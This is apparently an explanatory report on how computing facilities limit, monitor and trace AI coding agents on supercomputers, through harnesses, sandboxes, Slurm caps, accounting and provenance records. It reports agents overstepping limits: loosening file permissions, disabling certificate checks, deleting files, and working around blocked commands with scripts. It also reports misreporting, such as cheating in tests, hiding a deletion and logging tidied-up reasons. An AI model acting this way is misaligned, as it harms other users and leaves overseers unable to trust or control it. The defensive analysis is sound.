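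## What technical limits can a facility set, and how well do they work?

If the agent tries to charge a rejected alloy job to the battery project, several limits could still stop it. The agent may have read an instruction not to do this, the harness may require the scientist's approval or block the attempt, and the scheduler may refuse the job. Facilities already use all of these limits, but some work only if the agent or its user cooperates.

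### Instructions that the agent reads

The easiest limit to set up is a text file that the harness gives the model at the start of each session. The University of Southern California's Center for Advanced Research Computing (CARC) supplies one on its two clusters, Discovery and Endeavour. The file describes the file systems, storage quotas and software modules, explains how to check a Slurm account before submitting a job, and lists files that the agent should leave alone.

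Such a file should help most when an agent doesn't know the local rules. On the Harvard cluster, Zheng and colleagues found that 57 percent of the agent users who had failures ran into the same failure on at least two occasions, because a new session usually starts without what the agent learned in the last one. Within a session, agents learn quickly. After a job ran out of memory, they resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for people.

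But nothing forces an agent to follow the file, which CARC describes as "guidance rather than a hard stop". At Harvard, some agents responded to errors by giving every user on the machine access to files or by turning off the checks that confirm a website's identity. Zheng and colleagues don't report whether those agents had read a rule against this, so it is unclear how often agents break rules they have read.

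Instructions require almost nothing from the researcher, but a facility can't keep adding to them for every new problem. NERSC notes that models usually perform better when given less irrelevant material.

### Asking the user

Utah's CHPC tells users not to let an agent run any command without their explicit approval. In principle, this can stop any mistake the user recognises, including a batch script with the wrong project name.

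Users tire of reading permission prompts, and NERSC warns about this approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts and started a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts turned off.

Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so Anthropic also tested how people respond to a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

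Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify asking users less often. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so a scientist whose colleagues' data is in the next directory might read requests more carefully. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were low from the start. At nearly one request a minute, which is plausible for an agent at Harvard, a user would reach 50 prompts in about an hour.

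People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so these figures don't show that reviewing plans helps them catch dangerous mistakes more often. Still, the difference is a good reason to show the materials scientist all 65 runs in one table.

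Anthropic's alternative, Claude Code's automatic classifier, blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. At Anthropic, it stopped Claude from deleting things in ways that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. But the classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A heavy calculation on a login node is none of these, so a facility shouldn't rely on it to enforce its rules.

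### What a sandbox adds

NERSC distinguishes between a sandbox, which determines what an agent can technically do, and an approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before going outside the sandbox. With both, an agent can do routine work inside the sandbox without prompting its user for approval.

Many harnesses offer similar access settings. In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but not change them. In workspace-write mode, which NERSC recommends on Perlmutter, it can also change files in its working directory. Full-access mode removes these restrictions. NERSC advises using that mode only in an isolated environment, such as a container with no network access and read-only copies of any shared data.

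For the alloy study, workspace-write mode would protect a colleague's results from accidental deletion if the scientist started the agent in a new directory. It would not keep the battery data private, because the agent can still read everything the scientist can. If the agent needed to edit shared files, the scientist would have to copy them into the new directory.

A sandbox also has to cover the programs that the agent starts. NERSC warns that the boundary is otherwise "much weaker than it appears". A sandbox around the agent on the login node would not normally cover batch jobs, because Slurm starts them, usually on another node. An agent that cannot delete a directory itself might still be able to submit a job that deletes it.

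### USC's harness

USC CARC's "CARC harness" is a set of additions to Claude Code and Codex that combines instructions, fixed rules and a live check. CARC has installed it on the login and compute nodes of both clusters.

The fixed rules sort some actions into "allow", "ask" and "deny". For example, they stop an agent from reading the user's private SSH keys or changing system files, and they turn off the mode that skips approval prompts. The system administrator owns the files containing these rules, so users can't loosen the rules in the copies of the tools that CARC supports.

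The live check is a script that runs before each shell or file action. It inspects the command or path, blocks the action, allows it or prompts the user, and records the decision in an audit log. It handles rules that depend on context. If an agent tries to start a parallel program or a Jupyter server on a login node, the check blocks the attempt and directs the agent to use a Slurm job. An ordinary Python script needs one confirmation, so quick tests stay easy. File edits and routine Git commands go through without a prompt.

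The check also blocks destructive commands aimed at another group's project directory, even when the file permissions would allow them.

Before an agent submits a job, the user sees the batch script and can check its project, queue and size. The scientist could then notice the battery project's name. A job that fails overnight would wait until someone approved its resubmission, as under Arizona's rule.

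CARC first tested the live check with an automated program, which sent it hundreds of made-up actions, without executing any, and confirmed that it gave the expected answer to each. During a maintenance window, staff then ran the agents through more than 60 real scenarios on the clusters and adjusted the rules in response. CARC gives no error rate for new situations, where the check would probably do worse than on the scenarios staff used to tune the rules.

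The main gap in CARC's managed Codex settings, which CARC acknowledges, is that they don't govern copies of an agent that users install themselves. CARC says a hard boundary across the cluster would also require network and credential controls, and it documents how to set those up.

Zheng and colleagues point out that inspecting an agent's commands isn't enough, because the agent can achieve the same effect as a blocked command indirectly, through a script or another program. They recommend also enforcing limits in the operating system, where it matters less how the agent phrased its request.

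### Livermore's Blackhole

Lawrence Livermore's computing centre uses a sandbox called Blackhole to limit Codex, Claude Code and other coding agents to a defined set of directories and network addresses. The centre gives two reasons for this: agents have deleted files without asking, and they may upload files to the internet unexpectedly. Users load the laboratory's version of Codex or Claude Code, and a wrapper starts it inside the sandbox.

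By default, the agent can reach only the addresses of the laboratory's own services for AI models. A user who needs another address must ask the laboratory's security officers, specifying the address, the ports, the machine and the people who need access. The request can cover a group, and people who join the group later get access automatically.

Directories are easier to add, because users can do it themselves in a configuration file or when they start the agent. Blackhole does refuse to run at the top level of a home or workspace directory, but the file boundary still depends partly on the user's judgement, unlike the network boundary, which depends on a security officer. A user in a hurry could add a directory containing far more than the agent needs, and the agent could then damage anything there that the user can change.

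Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory advises researchers to create a dedicated directory for agent work and to download code and build software environments before they start. If they forget something, they can download it in a second terminal outside the sandbox, after checking what the agent has requested.

The Harvard data suggest how often this would interfere with agents' work. Of the agent users, 77.2 percent had an agent fetch something from outside the cluster, and 13.1 percent did so more than 100 times. Most of this traffic was code and data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly describes sandboxes in general as safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

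Restricting network access also limits the harm from prompt injection, for which fetched files are a likely source. An agent that followed a malicious instruction in a file would find it much harder to send data to an unapproved address. Downloading the file in advance doesn't remove the instruction.

LLNL suggests running most agent tasks inside an existing allocation of nodes, which keeps the work off the login nodes. This would also limit how much computing the agent can use, if it can't submit more jobs from inside the sandbox. LLNL's announcement doesn't settle whether it can, and includes no test results.

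### Limits in the operating system

Some limits apply whatever harness the agent uses. For example, ALCF caps the number of tasks (processes and threads) each user can run on a login node. Once a user reaches the cap, it blocks new tasks but leaves existing ones running. A runaway agent therefore can't fill a login node with thousands of processes, even if its user installed it privately or connected from a laptop.

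The cap is hard to get around, but reaching it can be confusing. Programs may hang, fail to start or report that a resource is "temporarily unavailable", which an agent could read as a reason to try again. The agent and its user also share one cap, so an agent that reaches it could prevent the user from starting programs on that node. ALCF warns that code editors with many extensions or AI features are especially likely to reach the cap, so it also affects people who are doing nothing wrong.

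Other operating-system controls keep users apart. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory tries to make each user feel that they have a personal supercomputer. Users can't see one another's processes or jobs, can share files only through approved project groups, and by default can't connect to another user's running programs.

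These measures predate most agent use, but they would contain several of the problems seen at Harvard. If an agent put a secret key on a command line, other people on the node would not see it, and a server that the agent started carelessly would be much less exposed to them. The measures also make sharing harder. A user can't simply open a directory to a colleague in another group, and support staff need special tools to make common data sets available to everyone.

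These measures separate accounts, though, so they would not keep the scientist's own agent away from the battery files.

The file system is harder to protect. Facilities routinely cap how much data a user can store, but Zheng and colleagues note that large parallel file systems offer little control over how fast a user can list directories and look up files. Agents searched directory trees about eight times as often per user as people did, and one agent searching a large tree can slow the file system for everyone. A strict limit on these operations might slow a legitimate parallel job, and a badly designed one could increase the load by causing agents to retry.

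### Checking a job before submission

A mistake in a batch script is easiest to fix before the job joins the queue. *LARA-HPC* (Dawson, Beal and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for simulating atoms and molecules. The language model works on the user's own workstation and never gets a command line on the supercomputer. A separate program, remotemanager, fills in a job template, copies the files, submits the job and retrieves the results.

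The template limits what the model can change. In an example for Fugaku, a supercomputer in Kobe, Japan, the user fixes the project, the queue and a two-hour time limit. The model can choose the number of nodes and how to divide the work among processors. It can't rewrite the rest of the batch script, which would prevent the switch to the battery project. The example template doesn't cap the number of nodes, although the queue presumably does.

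LARA then does a dry run, in which the simulation program reads its inputs and sets up the calculation but doesn't perform it. In one example, the model wrote code that specified an impossible magnetic state for a hydrogen atom. The code was valid, but the simulation program rejected it because the atom has only one electron.

A dry run can also prevent a job from running out of memory. Dawson and colleagues asked the agent to plan a 291-atom simulation of a water molecule on a surface. Each Fugaku node could safely use about 26 gigabytes, or 6,656 megabytes for each of its four processes. The dry runs showed that each process would need 6,935 megabytes on eight nodes and 5,473 on ten, so the agent recommended ten. Without the dry runs, the scientist might have learned that eight nodes were too few only after a job had waited in the queue and crashed.

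A dry run can't show whether the simulation answers the scientist's question, so a valid but wrong temperature would pass. LARA's design includes a later review for poor methods, unnecessary expense and misunderstood requests, but Dawson and colleagues had not yet built all of it. They present worked examples but no error rate, so it isn't clear how many mistakes the checks miss.

A dry run of only the simulation would also miss the faulty loop in the alloy study, where the only fault is the missing plotting program. A five-minute trial of the complete script would reveal the problem if it reached the last line.

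This approach creates a lot of work for developers of simulation software, because each program needs a dry run that reports errors clearly. Fixed tools also restrict the science, since small changes in method can require a new tool. LARA therefore lets the model write new workflow code and then validates it. The validation checks for errors, and it would be unwise to rely on it to stop harmful code.

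A check also has to be one the agent can't bypass. The university system that Liu and colleagues built can check a job against site rules, but the agent keeps an ordinary command line and can call `sbatch` directly. In their recorded cases, the agent submitted jobs this way, and none of them went through the checker. The researcher also owns the files containing the rules, unlike at USC.

### Limits in the scheduler

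The scheduler is harder to avoid because ordinary batch jobs have to go through it, but it also needs protection. *slurmctld DoS with a simple srun loop*, a support ticket from SchedMD, which develops Slurm, describes how ten small jobs that endlessly launched trivial programs could nearly halt scheduling. SchedMD responded with a limit on how fast each user can send requests, and the administrator who raised the problem said this effectively resolved it.

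That limit can slow legitimate work. In *RPC rate limit support* (2023), Nielsen, an administrator at the Technical University of Denmark, reported complaints from users whose software submitted 500 to 1,000 jobs at once. Under one configuration, Slurm accepted about two jobs every five seconds. At that rate, 1,000 jobs would take about 42 minutes to submit, while the 65 alloy jobs would take less than three. A job array avoids most of the delay by submitting many jobs in one request, but Nielsen found it hard to get arrays adopted in the users' software.

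To protect an allocation, a facility needs other settings. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* describes caps on the size and length of each job, the number of jobs and the total computing used. Slurm can apply them to a particular user within a particular project. Here is how they would affect the faulty loop of 64-node, 12-hour jobs:

| Slurm setting | Possible value | Effect on the faulty loop |
|---|---|---|
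| Size of each job (`MaxTRESPerJob`) | 64 nodes | None, because each repeat is the right size |
| Length of each job (`MaxWallDurationPerJob`) | 12 hours | None, because each repeat is the right length |
| Jobs queued or running (`MaxSubmitJobs`) | 65 | Keeps the queue short, but the agent can replace each job that fails |
| Jobs running at once (`MaxJobs`) | 4 | Slows the loop to 6,144 node-hours a day |
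| Time committed to running jobs (`GrpTRESRunMins`) | 3,072 node-hours | Also allows four full-size jobs at once |
| Total computing (`GrpTRESMins`) | 5,000 node-hours | Stops the loop after six full-size jobs |

(Slurm counts the last two in minutes, so staff would enter 184,320 and 300,000 node-minutes.)

Only the last setting ends the loop. A cap of 50,000 total node-hours would not help the scientist, because the loop could use the whole allocation before reaching it. A cap of 5,000 would stop the loop after six faulty jobs, which would use 4,608 node-hours, or about 9 percent of the allocation. The scientist would then have to check the results and ask staff to raise the cap, but that extra work seems worthwhile.

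The cap works properly only with Slurm's "safe" option, which starts a job only if it can finish within the limit. Without it, 20 of the alloy jobs might start together and use 5,000 node-hours in just under four hours, and Slurm would then kill them all before any had finished. With the option on, six would run and the rest would wait. Slurm also normally discounts past usage in these totals over time, so staff have to turn that off, or the agent would slowly regain node-hours it had already used.

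Slurm lets a facility set the usage factor for a class of service to zero, so jobs in that class add nothing to the total and can avoid the cap on total usage. A cap on the number of running jobs would at least slow a faulty loop in such a class.

These settings also don't distinguish the scientist's jobs from the agent's. A cap tight enough for the agent will restrict the scientist's own jobs in that project, unless the agent submits through a separate account, as it would with Oak Ridge's project tokens. A cap on the scientist's use of the alloy project would not limit the agent's jobs in the battery project.

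### Reserving the cost or charging afterwards

How well a limit on total computing works also depends on when the facility counts each job's cost. The Ohio Supercomputer Center uploads records of completed jobs once a day, according to its *Limiting charges with budgets*. A project that has used up its budget can't submit more jobs, but its queued and running jobs continue.

The University of Maryland deducts a job's estimated usage from its allocation when the job starts, based on the job's time limit, and corrects the amount when the job ends, according to its *Allocations and Job Accounting*. On Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois, a job stays in the queue if it requests more than the project's balance, according to NCSA's *Job Accounting*.

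Suppose all 65 alloy jobs fail on their last line, and the agent immediately resubmits them. Under Ohio's rule, the second batch could join the queue before the daily update and run to completion. The two batches would use 99,840 node-hours, almost twice the allocation. If the facility deducted each job's full cost when it started and held back jobs that the balance couldn't cover, the first batch would leave 80 node-hours and the second would not start.

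An even stricter limit reserves a job's compute time from the project's allocation when the job joins the queue. The agent would learn immediately that the second batch exceeded the remaining allocation, and could tell the scientist. If it saw only a list of waiting jobs, it might wait for days or submit more.

This protection can delay researchers who overestimate how long a job will take. If the scientist cautiously set a 24-hour limit on each 12-hour run, every job would reserve 1,536 node-hours. Only 32 could run at once, and the others would have to wait for unused time to return to the balance, even if the machine had free nodes.

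Either way, the first batch is lost, so the scientist still needs a smaller cap to protect most of the budget from a repeated mistake.

### Once the job is running

If an agent's job turns out to be harmful after it has started, staff can cancel it, but some of the limits above no longer help. SchedMD notes that lowering a limit does not cancel jobs that are already running. Removing the scientist's link to the project cancels the job immediately, but it also cancels every other job the scientist has running or queued there.

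Metere's company, Enclawed, has built a prototype that keeps checking whether a job still has permission to run and can pause or stop it. The only evidence so far that the prototype works is the company's own test in October 2026.

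## Can anyone trace how an agent's result was produced?

Suppose the alloy study stays within all its limits, and the scientist publishes a graph with one point for each of the 65 runs. A reader who doubts a point will want to know which job produced it, what settings that job used, and who or what chose them. The record of this information is the result's provenance. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities behind a piece of data, according to the documentation for prov, a Python package for handling such records.

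Provenance differs from reproducibility, which means that someone can repeat the work and get the same result. It also differs from correctness. If all 65 input files have the wrong temperature, the study can have a complete record and a reproducible graph, but the graph is still wrong.

Human researchers often fail to make their work reproducible. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. The listed software still installed for all of them, but only 1,203 ran without error and only 879 gave the original result. Missing software libraries were the most common cause of failure.

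### Entities, activities and agents

Many systems for recording scientific provenance build on PROV, a W3C standard from 2013. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains its three main elements. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a chart. An activity is a process, such as a simulation run, that uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or any kind of software, so the term covers much more than AI agents.

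A small PROV record for one alloy might contain two activities. The simulation used an input file and generated a results file, and the plotting program used the results file and generated a graph. The record links both activities to the AI agent and notes that the agent acted on behalf of the scientist. A reader can follow these links from the graph back to the input file and the person responsible.

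A PROV record is somebody's account of what happened. According to the prov documentation, two people can give conflicting accounts of the same event, and both can be valid PROV. The standard provides a common format, but readers still have to decide whose account to trust.

Ordinary workflow software can record provenance fairly easily because a researcher declares the steps in advance. It typically records each step's inputs, outputs, software and timing. This can use little computing power. In the most demanding test of *HyProv* (2025), one such system, the processing components used an average of 0.06 processor cores.

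A researcher can share the record in the Workflow Run RO-Crate format, which *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) describes. *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* (2021) described a plan for the format to list the inputs and outputs of the whole run, with detailed PROV records optional.

### What an agent adds

An AI agent chooses its steps as it runs, so a list of those steps doesn't fully explain how it produced a result. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) notes that a record showing that task B followed task A doesn't explain why the system chose B instead of C. At a minimum, the record also needs the model's version, the input it received, the rule behind the choice and the action that followed.

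A language model rarely applies an explicit rule. The closest equivalents are its instructions, the material it read and its stated reason. A full record would also include each tool call, the options the agent rejected and any human approvals. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) calls this "decision-level provenance", a record of who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected each action.

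The options an agent rejected affect how strong the evidence for its result is. If an agent analysed the alloy data in five ways and kept the one with the clearest trend, the graph is weaker evidence than it looks. Zheng and colleagues warn that a reviewer may be unable to tell the run behind a published result from the many abandoned variants.

### How Flowcept records an agent's work

Researchers at Oak Ridge and Argonne have extended PROV to cover AI agents. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, describe the extension and add it to Flowcept, Oak Ridge's open-source software for capturing provenance. It works as follows for an agent that gets its tools from an MCP server:

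1. When the server starts, Flowcept creates a record for the agent, with an identifier and a name.
2. The developer adds a one-line marker to the code of each tool. Whenever the agent calls that tool, Flowcept records the inputs, the outputs and where the tool ran.
3. The developer also puts a wrapper around the connection to the language model. Flowcept then saves each prompt and response, along with the model's name, provider and settings.
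4. Flowcept links each tool call to the agent and to any model responses that informed it.
5. A central service collects these records and stores them in the same database as the ordinary workflow steps.

A researcher can then trace a strange decision back to the prompt behind it, or a faulty value forward to every later result it affected. Souza and colleagues demonstrated such queries on a workflow that imitates Oak Ridge's 3D-printing project, where the agent's decision about one printed layer influences the next. They didn't test how often the queries would help someone find a real error.

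Flowcept has since run in production in the Oak Ridge greenhouse study. Rosendo and colleagues report that it added less than 1 percent to the total running time while recording every agent decision, model exchange and supercomputer job. They also publish a sample "provenance card", which summarizes one analysis. It lists 24 completed tasks, the Frontier node that ran the image analysis, the version of the code and the formula for ranking the plants, which used only their height.

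The card gives the location of the image model's weights but apparently not their hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. Without a hash, a reader couldn't tell from the card whether someone had since replaced the weights with a different file of the same name.

Flowcept can record only what passes through code a developer has prepared. In the greenhouse system, every language-model request goes through one gateway, so recording them doesn't depend on each programmer remembering to do it. But the scientist's coding agent on a login node may connect directly to a company's model, and acts through an ordinary command line. Zheng and colleagues note that this leaves "no natural point" at which to capture provenance.

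### Recording an agent that uses a command line

K-Dense BYOK, an open-source research assistant that runs on the user's own computer, tries to solve this problem by logging every action the agent takes, along with the model in use and the fingerprints of files the action read or changed. A shell command can change files without naming them, so the program compares the working folder before and after each command.

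Each link between an action and a file also gets a label. "Observed" means the program detected the tool referring to the file by name or found the change in its comparison. "Inferred" means a neighbouring action might have made the change. "Declared" means only the model's statement supports the link. The labels show readers which parts of the record are least certain.

The log doesn't yet record software library versions or random seeds, which set the starting point for a program's random numbers. It also omits work on remote machines, so it would probably miss batch jobs too.

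If nobody recorded provenance during the work, software may be able to reconstruct it later. *AgentTrails* (2026) uses an agent's raw logs to rebuild the links between steps, and requires no change to the agent's software. This could help with sessions that have already finished, although it can't recover actions missing from the logs.

A large folder of logs and scripts is harder to use than a structured record. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) had AI auditors look for false claims in research reports, and they did worse with a coding agent's unstructured folder than with DiscoveryAgent's structured record. In one case, all three auditors missed that a report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose and evaluate a model. The comparison used different auditing software for the two kinds of record, so it doesn't isolate the effect of structure.

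Connecting the records of an agent's work is probably a bigger obstacle than the computing time needed to make them. *ProvCards* (2026) notes that the separate tools in a scientific workflow each capture provenance independently. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action and making a tamper-evident record of it. For a typical agent on the Harvard cluster, that is about 0.03 seconds a minute.

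### The record behind one point

*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's record should connect each scientific claim to its evidence, as well as log prompts and tool calls. The alloy study shows what that would involve.

Job 48211, for example, was the first attempt at the point for alloy 12 at 900 kelvin. It failed after 40 minutes because the calculation didn't converge, meaning its successive estimates never settled on an answer. The agent loosened the tolerance, which sets how closely those estimates must agree, and submitted job 48307, which finished after 12 hours. The failed attempt used about 43 of the study's 80 spare node-hours.

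| Link | Entry for this point | What could write it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The scientist's message and the table of 65 runs | Harness |
| Model and instructions | Model version, harness version, fingerprint of the facility's instruction file | Harness or model gateway |
| Material read | The error in job 48211's log and a page of the simulation manual | Harness |
| Choice | Loosen the tolerance; reject a smaller time step because the run would exceed 12 hours | Harness, quoting the model |
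| Approval | The scientist approved the table but not the new tolerance | Harness or a separate approval service |
| Submitted files | Fingerprints of the batch script and the changed input file | Harness or submission service |
| Job | Number 48307, alloy project, 64 nodes, 12 hours, completed | Slurm |
| Software | Versions of the simulation program and its libraries | Batch script |
| Results file | Its fingerprint and the job number, 48307 | Batch script |
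| Graph | Fingerprints of the plotting script and the results file, and the row for alloy 12 | Plotting script |

A reader who follows the links back from the graph would learn that this point was calculated with a looser tolerance than the others, and that the scientist never approved the change. The point may still be right, but it makes sense to check it first.

Now suppose the batch script didn't save the job number with the results file. Both attempts left a file with an average value for alloy 12, but the first run failed, so its average covers only 40 minutes of simulation. The agent then copied both files into one folder, which changed their dates. Slurm still lists both jobs and the harness recorded both submissions, but nobody can show whether the plotted value came from the failed run or the complete one.

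One extra line in the batch script would have prevented this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agent records, recommends looking for such gaps when something goes wrong, by asking which relation is missing from the records.

### Can the agent's own records be trusted?

Much of the table relies on the harness, which is also the software under examination. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness alone wrote the record in all of them. In its tests, people and AI models who read such records could identify what had gone wrong in up to nine out of ten runs, but even the best reader noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made to the records.

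A common protection for logs is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one. If someone outside the project keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint, later edits to earlier entries can be detected. But a hash chain can't reveal an action that the harness never logged or an entry that was false from the start. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a test with 28 omissions and fabrications, in which a hash chain on the harness's own log caught none and a log kept outside the harness caught all of them.

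Zhao also gives a short proof that an outside record is necessary, which can be applied to the alloy study. Suppose the scientist claims to have approved every job the agent submitted, and the agent's log contains 66 approved jobs (the 65 in the study and one failed attempt). The log could be complete, or the agent could also have submitted a 67th job that the scientist didn't approve and the harness didn't log. The log would be identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from it alone whether the claim is true, no matter how securely the log is signed or sealed.

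The proof also shows that the claim is easier to refute than to support. One unapproved job refutes it if the record of approvals is complete, but supporting it requires a record that would have revealed any unapproved job.

Slurm can supply that record for jobs because neither the agent nor the scientist controls its database. A reviewer can match every submission in the agent's log to a Slurm job, and every Slurm job to a submission. If Slurm lists 67 jobs, something is missing from the agent's log. But the scientist and the agent use the same account, so the scientist may have submitted the extra job by hand. Zhao treats a similar case, involving an unexplained email, as undecidable until another record shows who sent it. A separate account for automated jobs, like the one at Oak Ridge, would make it much easier to tell who submitted the job.

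A reviewer can use Slurm's record to confirm that job 48307 ran, but not to find out why the agent loosened the tolerance, so the reviewer needs both records.

Even together, these records can't confirm that the agent's stated reason was the real one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, warns that an agent may log a tidied-up reason while acting on something else. The "choice" entry in the table is therefore weaker evidence than the job number or the fingerprints.

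Brueckner and colleagues' agent could presumably change its own provenance log. They stress that it has no tool for writing to the log, but the log is an ordinary text file in the project folder, and the agent can run shell commands with the researcher's permissions. A facility could prevent such changes by sending the log to a server where the user's account can't alter it.

Approvals have a similar problem if the only evidence is a click recorded by the agent's own interface. Zhao recommends that a separate service record each approval and exactly what it covers. If the scientist's approval included the fingerprint of each input file, a reviewer could see that the approval didn't cover the looser tolerance.

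### Models that change and prompts that stay private

A record can identify a model only as precisely as the model's provider does. In a study largely about reproducibility, Brueckner and colleagues compared their assistant with two commercial research platforms, Biomni Lab and Anthropic's Claude Science. Biomni Lab displays no version number and doesn't name the model behind the setting the researchers used. They also didn't record the version of Claude Science or of their own software.

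If a provider changes or withdraws a model, nobody can rerun a prompt on the original version. A laboratory that hosts an open-weight model can keep a copy and record its fingerprint. Even then, the same prompt may produce a different answer.

This is a smaller problem for the alloy study, because the simulation doesn't depend on the language model once the input file exists. Anyone with the batch script, the inputs, the right software and enough computing time can repeat job 48307 without an agent. The agent's decision to loosen the tolerance may not be repeatable, but a reader mainly needs to know that it happened. The problem is more serious if the model's judgement is the result, for example if the agent ranked the alloys by reading published papers.

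Repeating the job requires a record of the software, and whether a scientist gets one depends heavily on the harness. Brueckner and colleagues gave the same 20 research tasks to K-Dense BYOK and Claude Science, both running Claude Opus 4.8. K-Dense BYOK's output included a record of the software environment every time, while Claude Science's never did. K-Dense employees designed and ran this comparison. They note that Anthropic's documentation describes such a record inside the application, so Claude Science may have kept one that wasn't in the exported files, but a colleague who received only those files couldn't use it.

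Some records can't be published in full because the prompts contain unpublished data or other private material. Berkeley Lab's *Privacy and Terms of Use* warns users of its AI service that commercial providers may retain their data. A complete provenance log creates another copy of that data to protect.

*AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) mentions one compromise, which is to hide the content of an event but keep its place in the record. The materials scientist could publish the time and fingerprint of each prompt and show the text to a journal's reviewer in confidence. The reviewer could check that the text matched the fingerprint. Other readers would know when the scientist had instructed the agent, but not what the instruction was.

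### What do journals, funders and facilities require?

Most journals require authors to disclose AI use, but disclosure provides much less information than a traceable record. *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026), a survey by the commercial site Manusights, checked 49 publisher and journal policies in October and found that 44 require disclosure, most often in the methods section. A sentence saying that an agent ran the simulations might satisfy many of these policies, but it wouldn't help a reader find the specific job that produced a result.

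The journal *Science* goes further and asks for the full prompt, the tool and its version. This request is clear enough for a single question to a chatbot, but a coding agent's session can contain hundreds of prompts, and it is unclear how much of the session an author would have to publish.

*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found no AI disclosure policy at five major AI and computer-vision conferences, including ICML and AAAI, but found policies at the theoretical computer science conference STOC and two cryptography conferences.

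The World Conference on Research Integrity (2026) hosts a plan to create a global standard for disclosing AI use in research. The standard is meant to cover all kinds of AI agents and every research task that might influence the results. The second of three rounds of consultation ran from July to October 2026, so the standard is not yet in force.

No major US research funder appears to require a provenance record for work done by agents. The National Institutes of Health has a rule about AI, but it concerns grant applications. The agency won't consider those that AI has substantially written.

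Of the laboratories' guidance, Berkeley Lab's *Generative AI Tools in Research* comes closest to recommending provenance records. It advises researchers to log any processing that uses generative AI, so that others can reproduce the work, and to declare the tools in the methods section. It doesn't specify what the log should contain.

Computing facilities ask for less. ACCESS requires users to acknowledge the specific computing resources that contributed to a publication, which would identify the machine but not the job. The University of Arizona requires researchers to approve an agent's actions, but its policy doesn't require them to keep a record of what they approved.

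The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These must be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for some products, according to Zhao. An agent's classification depends on its use, and one that runs alloy simulations probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

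## How can an agent's results be checked?

Wasted computing time is fairly easy to notice. If an agent keeps resubmitting a failed job, the project's balance falls faster than planned and Slurm lists every repeat. A wrong parameter is much harder to spot. Suppose the agent sets the temperature for one alloy to 800 kelvin when the scientist wanted 900. The job uses the usual 768 node-hours, Slurm marks it as completed, and the output is a reasonable number for that alloy at 800 kelvin. A complete provenance record would include the wrong setting, but somebody would still have to compare it with the scientist's request.

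### More output than anyone can read

In August 2026, a team of computational scientists described using Codex and Claude Code for molecular simulations, mostly on Frontier. People supervised the work throughout, setting the scientific goals and correcting the agents.

Given little more than Frontier's user guide, the agents helped install some difficult software. Codex set up MACE, which uses a neural network to predict the forces between atoms, and connected it to a widely used simulation program. Claude Code prepared a software environment for CP2K, a chemistry program, in 10 to 20 minutes, while the team estimates that an experienced user would need one or two hours. Those times cover writing the configuration files but not compiling the software, which was harder. One library wouldn't compile because of a bug in the installation tool, and finding the cause took extensive debugging.

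The team also tested three ways of launching MACE's training on two to eight GPUs. Torchrun worked in all seven cases, while the Slurm and MPI methods failed in all seven. (MPI is a standard way for processes in a parallel program to exchange messages.) A later training run finished its ten passes through the data but hit its 20-minute time limit during post-processing, so Slurm presumably recorded a timeout even though the training had worked.

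The most scientific task was to simplify a model of RNA by replacing groups of atoms with single "beads". This saves computing time, but a model with too few beads can leave out important chemistry, such as how the molecule interacts with water, and still run normally. Codex helped the team turn different arrangements of beads into numerical tests, in some cases more than 1,000 times faster by the team's estimate. This task alone produced about 94,000 files. At one minute per file, checking them all would take about 1,570 hours, or 39 working weeks.

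Many of the files hold training data or routine output that a program can check, so nobody would read every one. But a person still has to judge whether the beads preserve the right chemistry. The team presents this as early experience and made no controlled comparison with people working unaided, so the speed-ups are rough estimates.

### How often do agents cut corners?

How much checking an agent's work needs depends partly on how often the agent cheats, which varies widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each scenario variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. In one example, an agent that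 had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

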